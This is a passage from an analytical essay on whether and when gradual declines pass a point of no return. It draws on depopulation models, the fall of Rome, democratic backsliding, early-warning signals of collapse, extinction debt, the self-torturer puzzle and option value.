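The calculation assumes that for centuries parents will go on having too few children to replace themselves. Geruso and Spears find 27 countries with good records in which women's lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. They also cite a projected 90 percent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) write that humanity is probably already below replacement, for the first time ever. When they separate a common worldwide component from the trends of 236 countries, 219 of the country trends point downwards and none is levelling off. Their best guess is only a small rebound "short of a large change in society".

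In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf objects that Spears and Geruso dismiss the chance that later generations will want more children. The objection has some merit, because the record of 27 countries starts with women born in 1950 and so covers one or two generations, while the threshold in the example is about ten generations away. The countries also share much of their culture and technology, so they are not 27 independent tests. Although the record is good evidence that low fertility doesn't correct itself quickly, it is weak evidence that it never will.

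Jones mentions that groups with high fertility might eventually take over, as Hanson expects the Amish and the Haredim to do. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility is falling in such groups too and that many children leave them. They cite simulations in which a group with consistently high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is more than four centuries after the threshold in the example. The population in year 700 would be about 240 million, or 3 percent of the original 8 billion, and a growing group could still repopulate the planet, whatever the planner preferred.

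Jones also suggests that new discoveries could reduce mortality to zero. If each woman has 1.7 children on average, longer lives only delay the decline, because every generation is still smaller than the last. If nobody dies, however, the population grows even with a low birth rate.

### Whether a shrinking population must stagnate

Some economists get more optimistic results from other models. Tajiri and Nakamura (2023) study an economy that accumulates both equipment and skills, and income per person keeps growing in the long run in every case they find. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity and output can outpace the fall in population if research is effective enough. Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2024), in *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects*, find that slower population growth can raise or lower income growth, depending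 on how strongly class sizes affect education.

Jones had already answered two versions of this idea. A shrinking population has more machines per person only if it shrinks faster than the machines wear out, and populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year, while machines lose 3 to 5 percent of their value. Better education can't easily replace the missing people, because each generation starts from nothing and spends about the same number of years at school, so the skills learned in that time would have to keep rising without limit. These replies make permanent growth look unlikely without new ideas, but they don't establish how many people are needed to produce those ideas.

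In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, Kuruc (2024) accepts that more people find ideas faster but denies that this makes anyone's life better. Suppose that a cure takes a trillion person-years of work. Ten billion people find it after 100 years, and twenty billion find it after 50. Either way, humanity lives a trillion person-years without the cure. A larger population brings both the ideas and the people forward in time, which Kuruc describes as a change in the speed of history. The important quantity is then the number of people who ever live.

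The argument works well for comparing stable populations of different sizes, but it is much less reassuring about a population that shrinks forever. If a population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, all its future person-years add up to 200 times its starting size, as many as a stable population of that size would live in 200 years. For 8 billion people, that is 1.6 trillion person-years, so a cure that takes two trillion person-years to find would never be found.

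A smaller population may also be easier to wipe out. Geruso and Spears imagine an asteroid that people can deflect at a fixed cost. A tax of 0.1 percent on 10 billion people would raise more than a tax of 50 percent on 10 million equally rich people. *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a summary of their chapter, stresses that low fertility could therefore close off a good future even if it didn't last forever. Kuruc agrees that if a natural disaster comes on a fixed date, more people will have lived before it if the population is larger. But if humanity is going to invent what destroys it, a larger population invents it sooner, and the same number of people live in either case.

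Jones assumes that people never lose knowledge, although Henrich's model of Tasmania suggests that shrinking populations can. Kuruc tests losses of 0.1 and 0.3 percent a year but admits there is hardly any evidence for the true rate. In the dated example, a loss of 0.3 percent a year would make income peak around year 183 and then fall, which would at least give people a visible sign that something was wrong.

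### Artificial intelligence as a way out

The first escape Jones lists is AI, which could produce the ideas that missing people would have had. Most surveyed researchers already regard AI as transformative, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026). In principle, AI could let small teams do work that used to require larger ones.

More research doesn't always mean faster progress. The same review notes that the number of publications has grown enormously over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat, and that AI may widen the gap if it speeds up writing papers but not the slower stages of research. In a model from *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes ideas easier to combine but also leads researchers to combine ideas that are closer together, so knowledge grows more slowly beyond a certain level of automation. *Preparing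 for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts far faster progress from AI. In its calculation, AI research effort grows very rapidly once it matches human effort, and a decade then brings more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace.

In Jones's equation, a one-time improvement in AI delays the threshold but doesn't remove it. If AI doubles everyone's research output in year 261, x drops from 1,020 to about 607, and the economy takes another 82 years to reach the threshold. The same doubling in year 0 delays the crossing by only 9 years, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. For income to rise without limit, AI's contribution has to keep growing by at least half a percent a year, the rate at which the population shrinks. Even then, the population would keep shrinking toward zero.

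## What past declines show, in hindsight and in advance

Jones can date the threshold in his model because he wrote its equations. Nobody has such equations for a real civilization, so historians looking for the last chance to reverse a past decline have to argue about what would have happened if a particular battle or invasion had gone differently.

### The last chance to save the Western Roman Empire

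The Western Roman Empire is the most famous case. Its conventional end is 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the emperor Romulus Augustulus, but by then the western court controlled little outside Italy. Historians who think the fall was avoidable disagree about when it became inevitable, and emphasize different dates, including 378, 406, 439 and 468.

In 378, at Adrianople in modern Turkey, Goths who had crossed the Danube as refugees two years earlier killed the emperor Valens and about two thirds of his army. Alessandro Barbero, in *The Day of the Barbarians* (2007), presents this as the battle that led to the empire's fall. If Valens had waited for reinforcements from the west and won, Rome could have broken up the Goths and settled them as ordinary subjects. Instead, a treaty in 382 left them with their own leaders, and a Gothic army sacked Rome in 410. But Valens ruled the eastern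 half of the empire, which lost the battle and still survived until 1453. Adrianople may have started the trouble, but it is a poor candidate for the western empire's last chance to survive.

At the end of 406, Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine into Gaul, and three years later they entered Spain. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), emphasizes the invasions and civil wars of this period. Taxes paid for the army, so each ravaged province meant fewer soldiers to protect the others. The frontier might have held if the general Stilicho hadn't needed his best troops to fight the Goths in Italy. The empire then partly recovered. By 418 the general Constantius had defeated several usurpers, and Goths in Roman service had destroyed one of the two Vandal groups in Spain.

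Chris Wickham, in *The Inheritance of Rome* (2009), puts more weight on 439, when the Vandal king Geiseric captured Carthage. North Africa was the richest part of the West and supplied Rome with grain and much of its revenue. In a law of 444, the emperor Valentinian III admitted that his taxes no longer covered the army's food and clothing. With Africa, he could have gone on paying his soldiers. The Romans tried to retake Africa, but in 441 the eastern troops waiting in Sicily had to go home because the Huns had attacked the Balkans.

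In *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), Peter Heather dates the western empire's last chance to 468. The eastern emperor sent a fleet of about a thousand ships against the Vandals, who destroyed much of it with fire ships near Carthage. A victory would have given the western emperor Anthemius the African revenue to rebuild an army. The plan was militarily feasible, since an eastern force of about 15,000 conquered the Vandals in 533. But Anthemius's general Ricimer had him killed in 472, and the revenue might have strengthened Ricimer instead.

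Even with fifteen centuries of hindsight, the proposed dates are 90 years apart. Part of the disagreement is about which actions to count. The expedition of 468 depended on money and ships from Constantinople, and if we count only what the western court could do by itself, its last chance was probably gone by the early 440s. Historians can also differ on how low the chance of recovery must fall before they call the decline irreversible. Suppose they all agreed that the chance was 80 percent after Adrianople, 55 percent after the Rhine crossing, 20 percent after the loss of Carthage and 2 percent after 468. Those who set the threshold at 60 percent would choose 406, those who set it at 25 percent would choose 439, and those who set it at 10 percent would choose 468.

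Romans at the time had much less evidence than we do. In 417 the Gallic nobleman Rutilius Namatianus wrote that Rome had the power to grow through its misfortunes. The claim looks naive now because the Vandals took Carthage 22 years later, but nobody could have known that in 417, when Constantius was winning. Anyone living through a decline has the same problem, because whether it can be reversed depends partly on later events, as Rome's did on the Hun attack of 441.

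What the West lost for good is also disputed. Ward-Perkins documents a steep fall in living standards, down to the quality of pottery and the size of cattle, but Europe eventually surpassed Roman levels. A single empire over most of Europe never came back. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argues that its absence helped make modern economic growth possible, because rival states had to compete. If he is right, the Western Empire passed a point of no return and humanity's potential increased.

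### How often democracies recover

Measuring how often declines reverse requires more cases than one empire. Political scientists have many, because about half the world's countries have lost some democracy since 1900, many of them more than once. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, measure these losses on an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1. In their study, a decline starts when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total drop is at least 0.10. It ends when the score clearly rises again or stays roughly level for five years. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the decline's end, the decline and the rise together count as a turnaround.

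By these rules, 98 of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022 turned around (48 percent). Since the mid-1990s, 32 out of 46 have done so (70 percent). In 93 percent of turnarounds, the country roughly regained its earlier level of democracy or exceeded it. With data up to 2023, Nord counts 102 turnarounds among 198 declines.

The 70 percent figure is probably too high, because it leaves out 40 declines that were still ongoing in 2022. If none of those reversed, the reversed share of declines since the mid-1990s would be 32 out of 86, or 37 percent. Some surely will reverse, but declines that people stop quickly, which are also the easiest to undo, are more likely to be among the finished ones.

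The five-year limit also affects which recoveries the study counts. Argentina's return to democracy in 1973 counts as a turnaround, although the army took power again in 1976. The country's return to democracy in 1983 has lasted more than forty years but does not count, because it came six years after the decline had ended.

The same rule affects V-Dem's claim about a point of no return. V-Dem, the Swedish research institute that maintains the index, warns that reversing autocratization becomes "close to impossible" after ten years. It says that no democracy has regained its former level after so long a decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Spain returned to democracy in the 1970s after almost forty years of Franco, and Chile in 1990 after more than sixteen of Pinochet, but these recoveries came too late to qualify as turnarounds. Ten years may well be the point after which a *quick*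 recovery is unlikely. GIGA, a German research institute, also finds that the length of a decline seems to matter more for recovery than its depth.

Other researchers doubt that the recoveries last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and found that nearly 90 percent failed to hold their regained level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi held it that long, and both were undemocratic again in the sixth year. Loyalists of the old regime often keep their posts in courts and ministries, and new leaders are reluctant to give up the powers they inherit. Bianchi and colleagues worry that each authoritarian episode may make the next recovery less likely, so that repeated reversals would add up to a slow decline.

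Their test is strict. A country fails it if its score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, so a drop of 0.06 counts as a failed recovery, even though Nord and colleagues would not count a drop that small as a decline. Five of the recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last.

Somer and McCoy (2026) use another strict standard and reach a similar result. Of 25 countries where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990, four regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Yet Bianchi and colleagues use the same country as an example of how hard recovery is, because its 2015 reforms stalled and its president tried to seize power in 2018. Depending on the definition, countries have reversed from 4 to 70 percent of recent declines.

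### Old states and local collapses

Data on premodern states cover much longer periods. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis, a method for studying lifespans, to test whether states become more fragile with age. A state's risk of ending in a given year rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The sample was 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), which contrasts them with people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years.

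If the risk of a state ending levels off at 0.8 percent a year, a 250-year-old state and an 800-year-old state both have 125 years left on average, so a state's age alone wouldn't show that it had passed a point of no return. Individual states may still weaken as they age, though. If fragile states end early, the old states in the sample are mostly sturdy ones, which could hide this weakening.

The end of a state may also be a small event. The dataset behind the study, described in Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state by its central institutions, so the people can carry on when the state ends. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), an ending can range from a new ruling elite to a full collapse with loss of government, writing and population. It can even leave most people better off if the old state was predatory.

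These cases are weak evidence about a global and permanent decline, because in almost every recorded case some people outside the decline could help. Several of the turnarounds that Nord and colleagues count are European countries that Nazi Germany occupied and Allied armies liberated. The Western Empire's last hope was a fleet from Constantinople. Neolithic Europe went through repeated booms and busts, but these were regional, and *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* notes that the continent's total population kept growing. Suppose that a declining society recovers within a century 60 percent of the time if it has healthy neighbours and 20 percent if it doesn't. A historian who studied only societies with healthy neighbours would put a global civilization's chance of recovery at 60 percent, three times the real figure.

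The historical record also can't include a permanent global decline that ended in extinction, since nobody would be left to write about it. There has been only one global civilization, it is a few centuries old, and its history isn't over. Local cases are more useful for studying how declines work, and researchers have used them to test whether societies show warning signs before they change abruptly.

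### How a system slows down near a threshold

A system close to some kinds of tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, which is called *critical slowing down*. Similarly, a ball in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a push, but it takes longer as the bowl becomes shallower and doesn't come back at all once the bowl is flat.

In a standard model, a quantity x changes at the rate p − x², where p is the distance to the threshold. While p is positive, x settles at √p, where the two terms cancel. If a shock pushes x a small distance d from that value, x returns at a rate of about 2√p × d. The recovery rate per unit of distance, 2√p, falls from 2 when p is 1 to 1 when p is 0.25, and to only 0.2 when p is 0.01. When p drops below zero, x no longer settles and keeps falling.

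Slow recovery leaves traces in yearly data, even though archaeologists usually can't observe a society recovering from a single bad harvest. Let *a* be the share of any departure from normal that remains a year later, and suppose random shocks of the same average size arrive every year. The correlation between one year's departure and the next, called the *autocorrelation*, then equals *a*. The variance, which measures how widely the data scatter around normal, is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), because old shocks are still fading when new ones arrive.

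| Autocorrelation (*a*) | Years for half of a shock to fade | Variance (one year's shocks = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Researchers therefore look for autocorrelation and variance that rise together. Variance alone is weaker evidence, because it also rises if the weather gets worse.

### Neolithic farmers and Pueblo builders

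Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for these signals in Neolithic Europe, where populations grew quickly after farming arrived and later collapsed. They used a catalogue of radiocarbon dates, according to the University of Maryland's *New Research By Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs*. Each date covers a range of possible years, and adding up the ranges for a region gives a curve that rises when more people leave more remains. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that such curves agree with the share of young people in cemeteries, which gives the method some independent support.

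Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) report that autocorrelation and variance rose before Neolithic collapses in seven of nine regions. They used simulations to check that gaps in the archaeological record and dating errors were unlikely to produce the pattern. According to *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), they also predicted collapses from the signals with good accuracy. But they already knew that these regions had collapsed, so the study provides little evidence about how often the same signals appear when no collapse follows.

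Tree rings give much better dates. For *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues counted the trees that builders in the American Southwest felled each year between about 500 and 1300. Building came in bursts, and between them people left their villages and changed their architecture and pottery. For each burst, the researchers removed the long-term trend from the data and calculated autocorrelation and variation over a moving window, usually 60 years long. They then tested whether these two measures rose towards the end of the burst, and compared each result with 1,000 randomized series that had the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations. The table gives the probability of getting such a rise by chance.

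| End of the period studied | Autocorrelation | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| 684 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 871 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1118 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1215 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1283 | 61% | 10% |

Together, the five autocorrelation results have about a 0.4 percent probability of arising by chance. Drought alone doesn't explain the changes, because the maize harvest had often been as bad or worse without any upheaval. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that inequality, violence and worn-out land gradually made people less attached to their way of life, until an ordinary bad harvest was enough to make them abandon it.

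The last row is the exception, because all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region after 1283 and moved south and southeast. Signals appeared before four changes that were followed by rebuilding in the same region, but not before the change that emptied it. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes, including climate and pressure from other groups, but note that the last period was too short for a strong test. Either way, these signals show that people were about to change how they lived, but not whether they would lose the ability to recover.

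### From a signal to a forecast

In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explained why studies of known collapses can mislead. They simulated a system that was not approaching any threshold but occasionally collapsed by chance. Many of the runs that collapsed showed the usual warning signals, because a streak of bad luck pushes a system further from normal before it collapses, and this looks like slow recovery in the data. Choosing cases because they collapsed can therefore produce the signals that researchers are looking for.

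The fallacy in the title is confusing the chance of a signal given a collapse with the chance of a collapse given a signal. Suppose 78 percent of collapsing societies show the signal, as seven of nine did in Neolithic Europe, and 20 percent of the others do too. If 5 percent of societies collapse in a given century, a society that shows the signal has only a 17 percent chance of collapsing. That is over three times the average and might justify some precautions, but five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody knows the real false-alarm rate for societies, and finding it would require data on many that survived.

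Many thresholds also give no such warning. Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that some ecological models shift abruptly without an earlier change in variance or autocorrelation. The signals depend on a resting state that slowly becomes less stable, so there is no reason to expect them when a civilization burns its last irreplaceable fuel. Jones's shrinking population wouldn't show them in year 261 either, because it isn't in a resting state and only passes the point where the best policy changes. One large shock can also tip a society, even if it has recovered quickly from small ones.

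Even a genuine signal gives a very imprecise date. Suppose a society's recovery rate was 0.20 a year a century ago and is 0.15 today. In the p − x² model, the distance to the threshold is proportional to the square of this rate, which has fallen from 0.0400 to 0.0225. If the distance keeps shrinking at the same speed, it will reach zero in about 129 years. If today's rate is actually 0.18, it will take 426 years, and if it is 0.12, it will take 56. Errors of this size are hard to avoid. With a rate of 0.15, the true autocorrelation is 0.86, but 60 years of data would often give an estimate as low as 0.79 or as high as 0.93, which correspond to rates of about 0.23 and 0.08.

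Climate researchers have far better data and still can't reliably date a tipping point. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures since 1870 to estimate that the Atlantic circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of calculation with different temperature records and different ways of inferring the circulation from them, and got estimates from 2050 to 8065. They conclude that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times from historical data. One reason is that the method assumes the system is approaching a tipping point and will keep doing so at the same speed.

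### Why people miss the crossing

In some declines, people have no reason to look for a threshold. *The Invisible Cliff* models farmers who settle on empty land. For a long time, food is plentiful and the population grows at a constant high rate. Then, within a short period, the land fills up and people are hungry from then on. The farmers can hardly detect the change more than a few generations ahead, because conditions stay good until shortly before it.

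If conditions do get worse, people may compare them with a past that had already declined. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural state and measured losses from there. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started, so it measured from a lower baseline. In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same pattern among fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest did.

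If a civilization loses 1 percent of its capacities per decade, someone with a forty-year career sees a loss of about 4 percent. The loss reaches 45 percent after six centuries, but it is spread over fifteen such careers. Old records would help, but only if people had measured the right thing and still trusted the numbers.

People also see declines that aren't there. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is getting worse, and have said so for at least 70 years. But survey answers about how people were behaving at the time stayed about the same over the decades. Complaints about the present, or a lack of them, are therefore poor evidence of whether a society is declining.

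Accurate measurements may still not be enough, because a loss can be certain long before it is complete. Ecologists call this *extinction debt*, after a 1994 paper by David Tilman and colleagues. In their model, a species lives in patches of habitat, dies out in some of them and spreads to others. For the species that wins every contest for space, the share of the landscape it occupies, p, changes each year by

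cp(1 − D − p) − mp

Here c is how fast the species spreads, m is how often it dies out in a patch, and D is the share of the landscape that people have destroyed. With no destruction, p settles at 1 − m/c. With destruction, it settles at 1 − D − m/c, which is zero or less once D reaches the share the species originally occupied. A species that lived on 20 percent of the landscape therefore can't survive the random destruction of 20 percent of it, even though most of the patches it occupied remain.

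The species can take a very long time to die out. Suppose m is 0.02 and c is 0.025, so the species starts on 20 percent of the landscape, and people then clear a random quarter of the land. The species immediately drops to 15 percent. It still has almost 10 percent after a century, 3.4 percent after 500 years, and 1.4 percent after a thousand. A biologist who visited during the first hundred years would find it in thousands of places. In the full model, the best competitors spread most slowly, so the dominant species are the first to be doomed, although conservationists usually worry about the rare ones.

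A state may also pass the point of no return long before it falls. If Wickham is right to emphasize the loss of Carthage, western emperors reigned for another 37 years without the revenue they needed to survive. In Tilman's model, however, a declining species begins to spread again if people restore enough land to bring the destroyed share below 20 percent before the species dies out. If people can't restore the land, they pass the point of no return when they clear it, but if they can, they don't pass it until the species dies out, perhaps thousands of years later.

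## Deciding when the point cannot be located

People living through a decline usually can't tell how close they are to a point of no return, but they still have to decide how far to let the decline go. Better information wouldn't always prevent disaster, because even a single person who knows every relevant fact can reach it through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

### The self-torturer

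In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Each increase is too small for him to feel, but he can feel the difference between distant settings, and at the highest ones he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0.

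The man is well informed, because at the start of each week he can try out and compare as many settings as he likes. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Such circular preferences are called *intransitive*, and he cannot use them to rank the settings from best to worst. If he moves up one setting each week, as he prefers, he reaches 1,000 after about 19 years.

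The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to environmental damage. People often explain pollution by conflicts of interest, since each country keeps the benefits of its own emissions and shares the harm with everyone else. Andreou argues that a group with no such conflicts could still ruin its environment, because each small act of pollution brings a real benefit and does negligible harm. A world government might therefore drift past a point of no return too.

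In a 2026 article republished by the University of Reading, the philosopher Luke Elson argues that climate change is harder than Quinn's case. The self-torturer gets only money, whereas some emissions currently provide food and medicine. Governments also face the temptation when they set policy. If Britain raised its aviation taxes slightly, some people might lose their jobs, and the effect on the climate would be negligible.

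### Whether rational choice theory has to change

Under orthodox rational choice theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility in every choice they face. If the self-torturer's preferences are reasonable, following this rule seems to lead him to setting 1,000.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the theory needs revision. They think the self-torturer has a *vague project*, which is to live a life relatively free of pain. Writing a good book is another vague project. Reading one more newspaper article won't stop an author from finishing the book, but an author who always reads one more will never finish. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. People with a vague project must do enough to complete it, so they can sometimes rationally pass up what would be best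 if they considered only that moment. The self-torturer can rationally stop at setting 30 even if 31 looks better.

Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast this with buying milk on the way home, when there are seven shops along the route. Someone who has passed six of them has to buy it at the seventh. A decline that will use up something irreplaceable also has a last chance to act, although people may not know when it is, while a steady decline has no such point.

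In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson defends the orthodox theory. He starts with a precise case in which each turn of the dial adds money worth 5 units of value and increases total pain by about a third. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so stopping at 10 is best, as orthodox theory implies. By setting 16, the self-torturer would be worse off than at the start. Real preferences are less exact, so the best setting lies somewhere in a blurred zone. Like the second premise of the sorites argument, the claim that one more turn is always worth taking is plausible at each step but false somewhere. Elson suggests picking any setting in the blurred zone.

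Asgeirsson replies that the self-torturer puzzle is not a true sorites argument. In a sorites argument about a heap, people eventually accept a step only because it follows from earlier ones. The self-torturer, however, can check each turn of the dial independently, and each time he finds more money and no extra pain. Elson concedes that if the increases in pain are truly imperceptible, it is hard to see what could justify refusing the money.

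Elson's account seems to fit gradual decline better, because a loss of prospects, unlike pain, can be real without anyone feeling it. If prospects can be measured on one scale, some steps must do more harm than good. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is more useful when the losses have no common scale. The practical advice is similar, since both accounts make it reasonable to stop anywhere within a certain range, and neither gives an exact stopping point.

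### Choosing a stopping point and keeping to it

Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if one more turn would better satisfy the man's preferences when he gets there. New information can justify changing the plan, but the attraction of the next $10,000 can't, because he knew about it when he planned. He therefore chooses the stopping point rather than discovering it, and the choice is partly arbitrary. In the University of Reading article, Elson says he would accept an occasional ache in his arm for £50,000, but that stopping at £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable.

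Michael Bratman, another defender of planning, argues that if the self-torturer abandons his plan for one more turn, the same reasoning will apply the following week, and he can expect to end up at a setting he regrets. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at setting 25, goes on to 26 and stops there. Perhaps nothing is, but someone who has just broken a plan for no new reason has little basis for expecting to keep the next one.

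White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a person who never made a plan can't break one, but if they drift to setting 1,000, they have made the same mistake as someone who abandoned a plan partway. White therefore judges people by the plans they could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not they adopted any. Civilizations rarely plan how far they will decline, so this version suits them better. A generation that inherits a gradual decline can't justify continuing it by pointing out that nobody set a limit.

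A civilization, however, spans many generations, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) is mainly concerned with people who remain accountable to the same lasting concerns throughout. A generation that neglects its irrigation works keeps the savings and leaves salty soil to its grandchildren, so it may never regret the neglect, and the grandchildren never agreed to its limits. Bratman's argument from regret then has little force, and something else has to keep the civilization within the limit.

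One option is to set constraints in advance so that later temptation makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them. A constitution or treaty could restrain a government similarly. But Odysseus needed the ropes for only part of the voyage, whereas a limit that later generations could never revise would itself be a kind of lock-in.

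### How the stakes move the limit

A simple calculation shows where to put a limit when the threshold is hidden. Suppose that each step of some convenient but damaging practice gains 1, and that the threshold is equally likely to be at any step from 51 to 150. Crossing it costs C, and nobody notices when it happens. If people stop after s steps, where s is between 50 and 150, their expected result is

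s − C × (s − 50)/100

| Last step taken | Crossing costs 1,000 | Crossing costs 100 | Crossing costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | −175 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 100 | −400 | 50 | 75 |
| 150 | −850 | 50 | 100 |

Each step after the fiftieth gains 1 and has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold, which causes a loss of C. If C is 1,000, the expected loss from each step is 10, so people should stop at step 50, the last one certain to be safe. If C is 50, the expected loss is only 0.5, so they should continue to step 150, even though they will certainly cross the threshold.

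When the stakes are high, the best estimate of the threshold is a very bad place to stop. Someone who stops at step 100, near the middle of the range, has an even chance of having already crossed the threshold. The limit therefore has to be close to the earliest point where the threshold could be.

The result is less extreme if the threshold is more likely to be near the middle. Suppose its probability rises evenly from step 51 to step 100 and then falls evenly to step 150. The best limit is then 52 if the loss from crossing is 1,000, and 75 if the loss is 100.

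In this example, unlike Quinn's, orthodox theory gives good advice throughout, because every step after 50 is a bad bet. People may still find that advice hard to follow. By step 60, there is a 90 percent chance that they haven't crossed the threshold. Even if they have, they won't have noticed, so either way the limit will seem to have been too strict. But they have learned nothing new about the threshold, and step 61 is as bad a bet as step 51 was.

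The value people give C depends on what they think they would lose by crossing the threshold. Someone who expects a peaceful, lasting society after the threshold may set C below 100 and see no need for a limit. Someone who thinks nearly all of humanity's potential is at stake will set it far above 1,000. These two people could agree on all the facts about the threshold and still choose limits a hundred steps apart.

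### When it pays to wait

If a study at step 50 could locate the threshold exactly, people could stop one step before it, which would yield 99.5 on average instead of 50. With a loss of 1,000 for crossing, the study is worth up to 49.5, about as much as all the steps taken so far. The later they do the study, the less it is worth, because they may already have crossed the threshold.

Economists call this kind of benefit *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it independently in the same year. Quasi-option value exists only when people face uncertainty, can't undo the decision, and can learn more before making it.

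For example, a civilization might be considering whether to burn its last easily mined coal, which would be worth 110. If later generations turn out to need that coal to rebuild, keeping it is worth 200, and if not, it is worth nothing. Both possibilities are equally likely, so keeping the coal is worth 100 on average and burning it looks slightly better. But if ten years of research would settle the question, people could wait, then keep the coal if it is needed and burn it if it isn't. That is worth 155 on average, 45 more than burning the coal now, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 45 in value.

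The same reasoning can justify delaying a remedy. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the idea to theories of investment, in which uncertainty can be a reason to postpone spending that a firm can't recover. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, for instance if the policy requires equipment with only one use.

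Suppose a government suspects that salt is ruining its fields. There is an even chance that the danger is real, in which case doing nothing will cost 200. Drainage would prevent the loss but costs 60, which the government can't get back. A ten-year survey would show whether the danger is real. Waiting for the survey and draining only if the danger is real would cost 30 on average, compared with 60 for draining now, so waiting looks better.

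This assumes that drainage will still work in ten years. Let x be the chance that, if the danger is real, it will be too late by then. The average cost of waiting is then 30 + 70x, which is worse than draining now if x is above 43 percent. If the possible loss is 2,000 instead of 200, waiting is worse when x is above about 3 percent.

In a decline, waiting often closes off options, just as acting can. People who want to keep their options open therefore have to compare what they could lose by acting with what they could lose by waiting. When the stakes are high, they can accept only a small risk of acting too late.

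### Reaction time and the time left

A decision to stop also takes time to carry out. In Elson's paper, a shepherd wants to build a cairn of 15 stones before nightfall, ten hours away, and needs half an hour for each stone. He can watch television for two and a half hours before he has to start. If he misses that moment, he might as well keep watching, because a partial cairn is worth nothing to him. The self-torturer never reaches such a moment. Further turns make things worse however far he has gone past his best setting, so stopping still helps.

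Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, include this timing problem in a measure of how serious an emergency is:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of a bad outcome, D is the damage it would do, τ is the time people need to react, and T is the time left to prevent the outcome. If τ is greater than T, people have lost control. Lenton and colleagues thought people might already have lost control of some climate tipping points, because the time left to prevent them could be close to zero and reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years.

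They added that people could still affect how fast the damage happens. About ten metres of sea-level rise might already be unavoidable, but that rise could take 10,000 years at 1.5°C of warming and less than 1,000 years above 2°C. In this respect the climate is more like the self-torturer's dial than the shepherd's cairn.

The ratio τ/T is a useful warning, but the full formula is a poor guide to priorities. Suppose two threats are equally likely and equally damaging. People need 10 years to deal with the first and have 20, while they need 30 years to deal with the second and have 3. The formula makes the second emergency 20 times greater, although people can still prevent only the first at their present speed.

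A decline can also lengthen the reaction time. Suppose a civilization has 60 years left to act and currently needs 20 years to react. It can wait up to 40 years if the reaction time stays the same, but only about 27 if weakening institutions add half a year to it every year.

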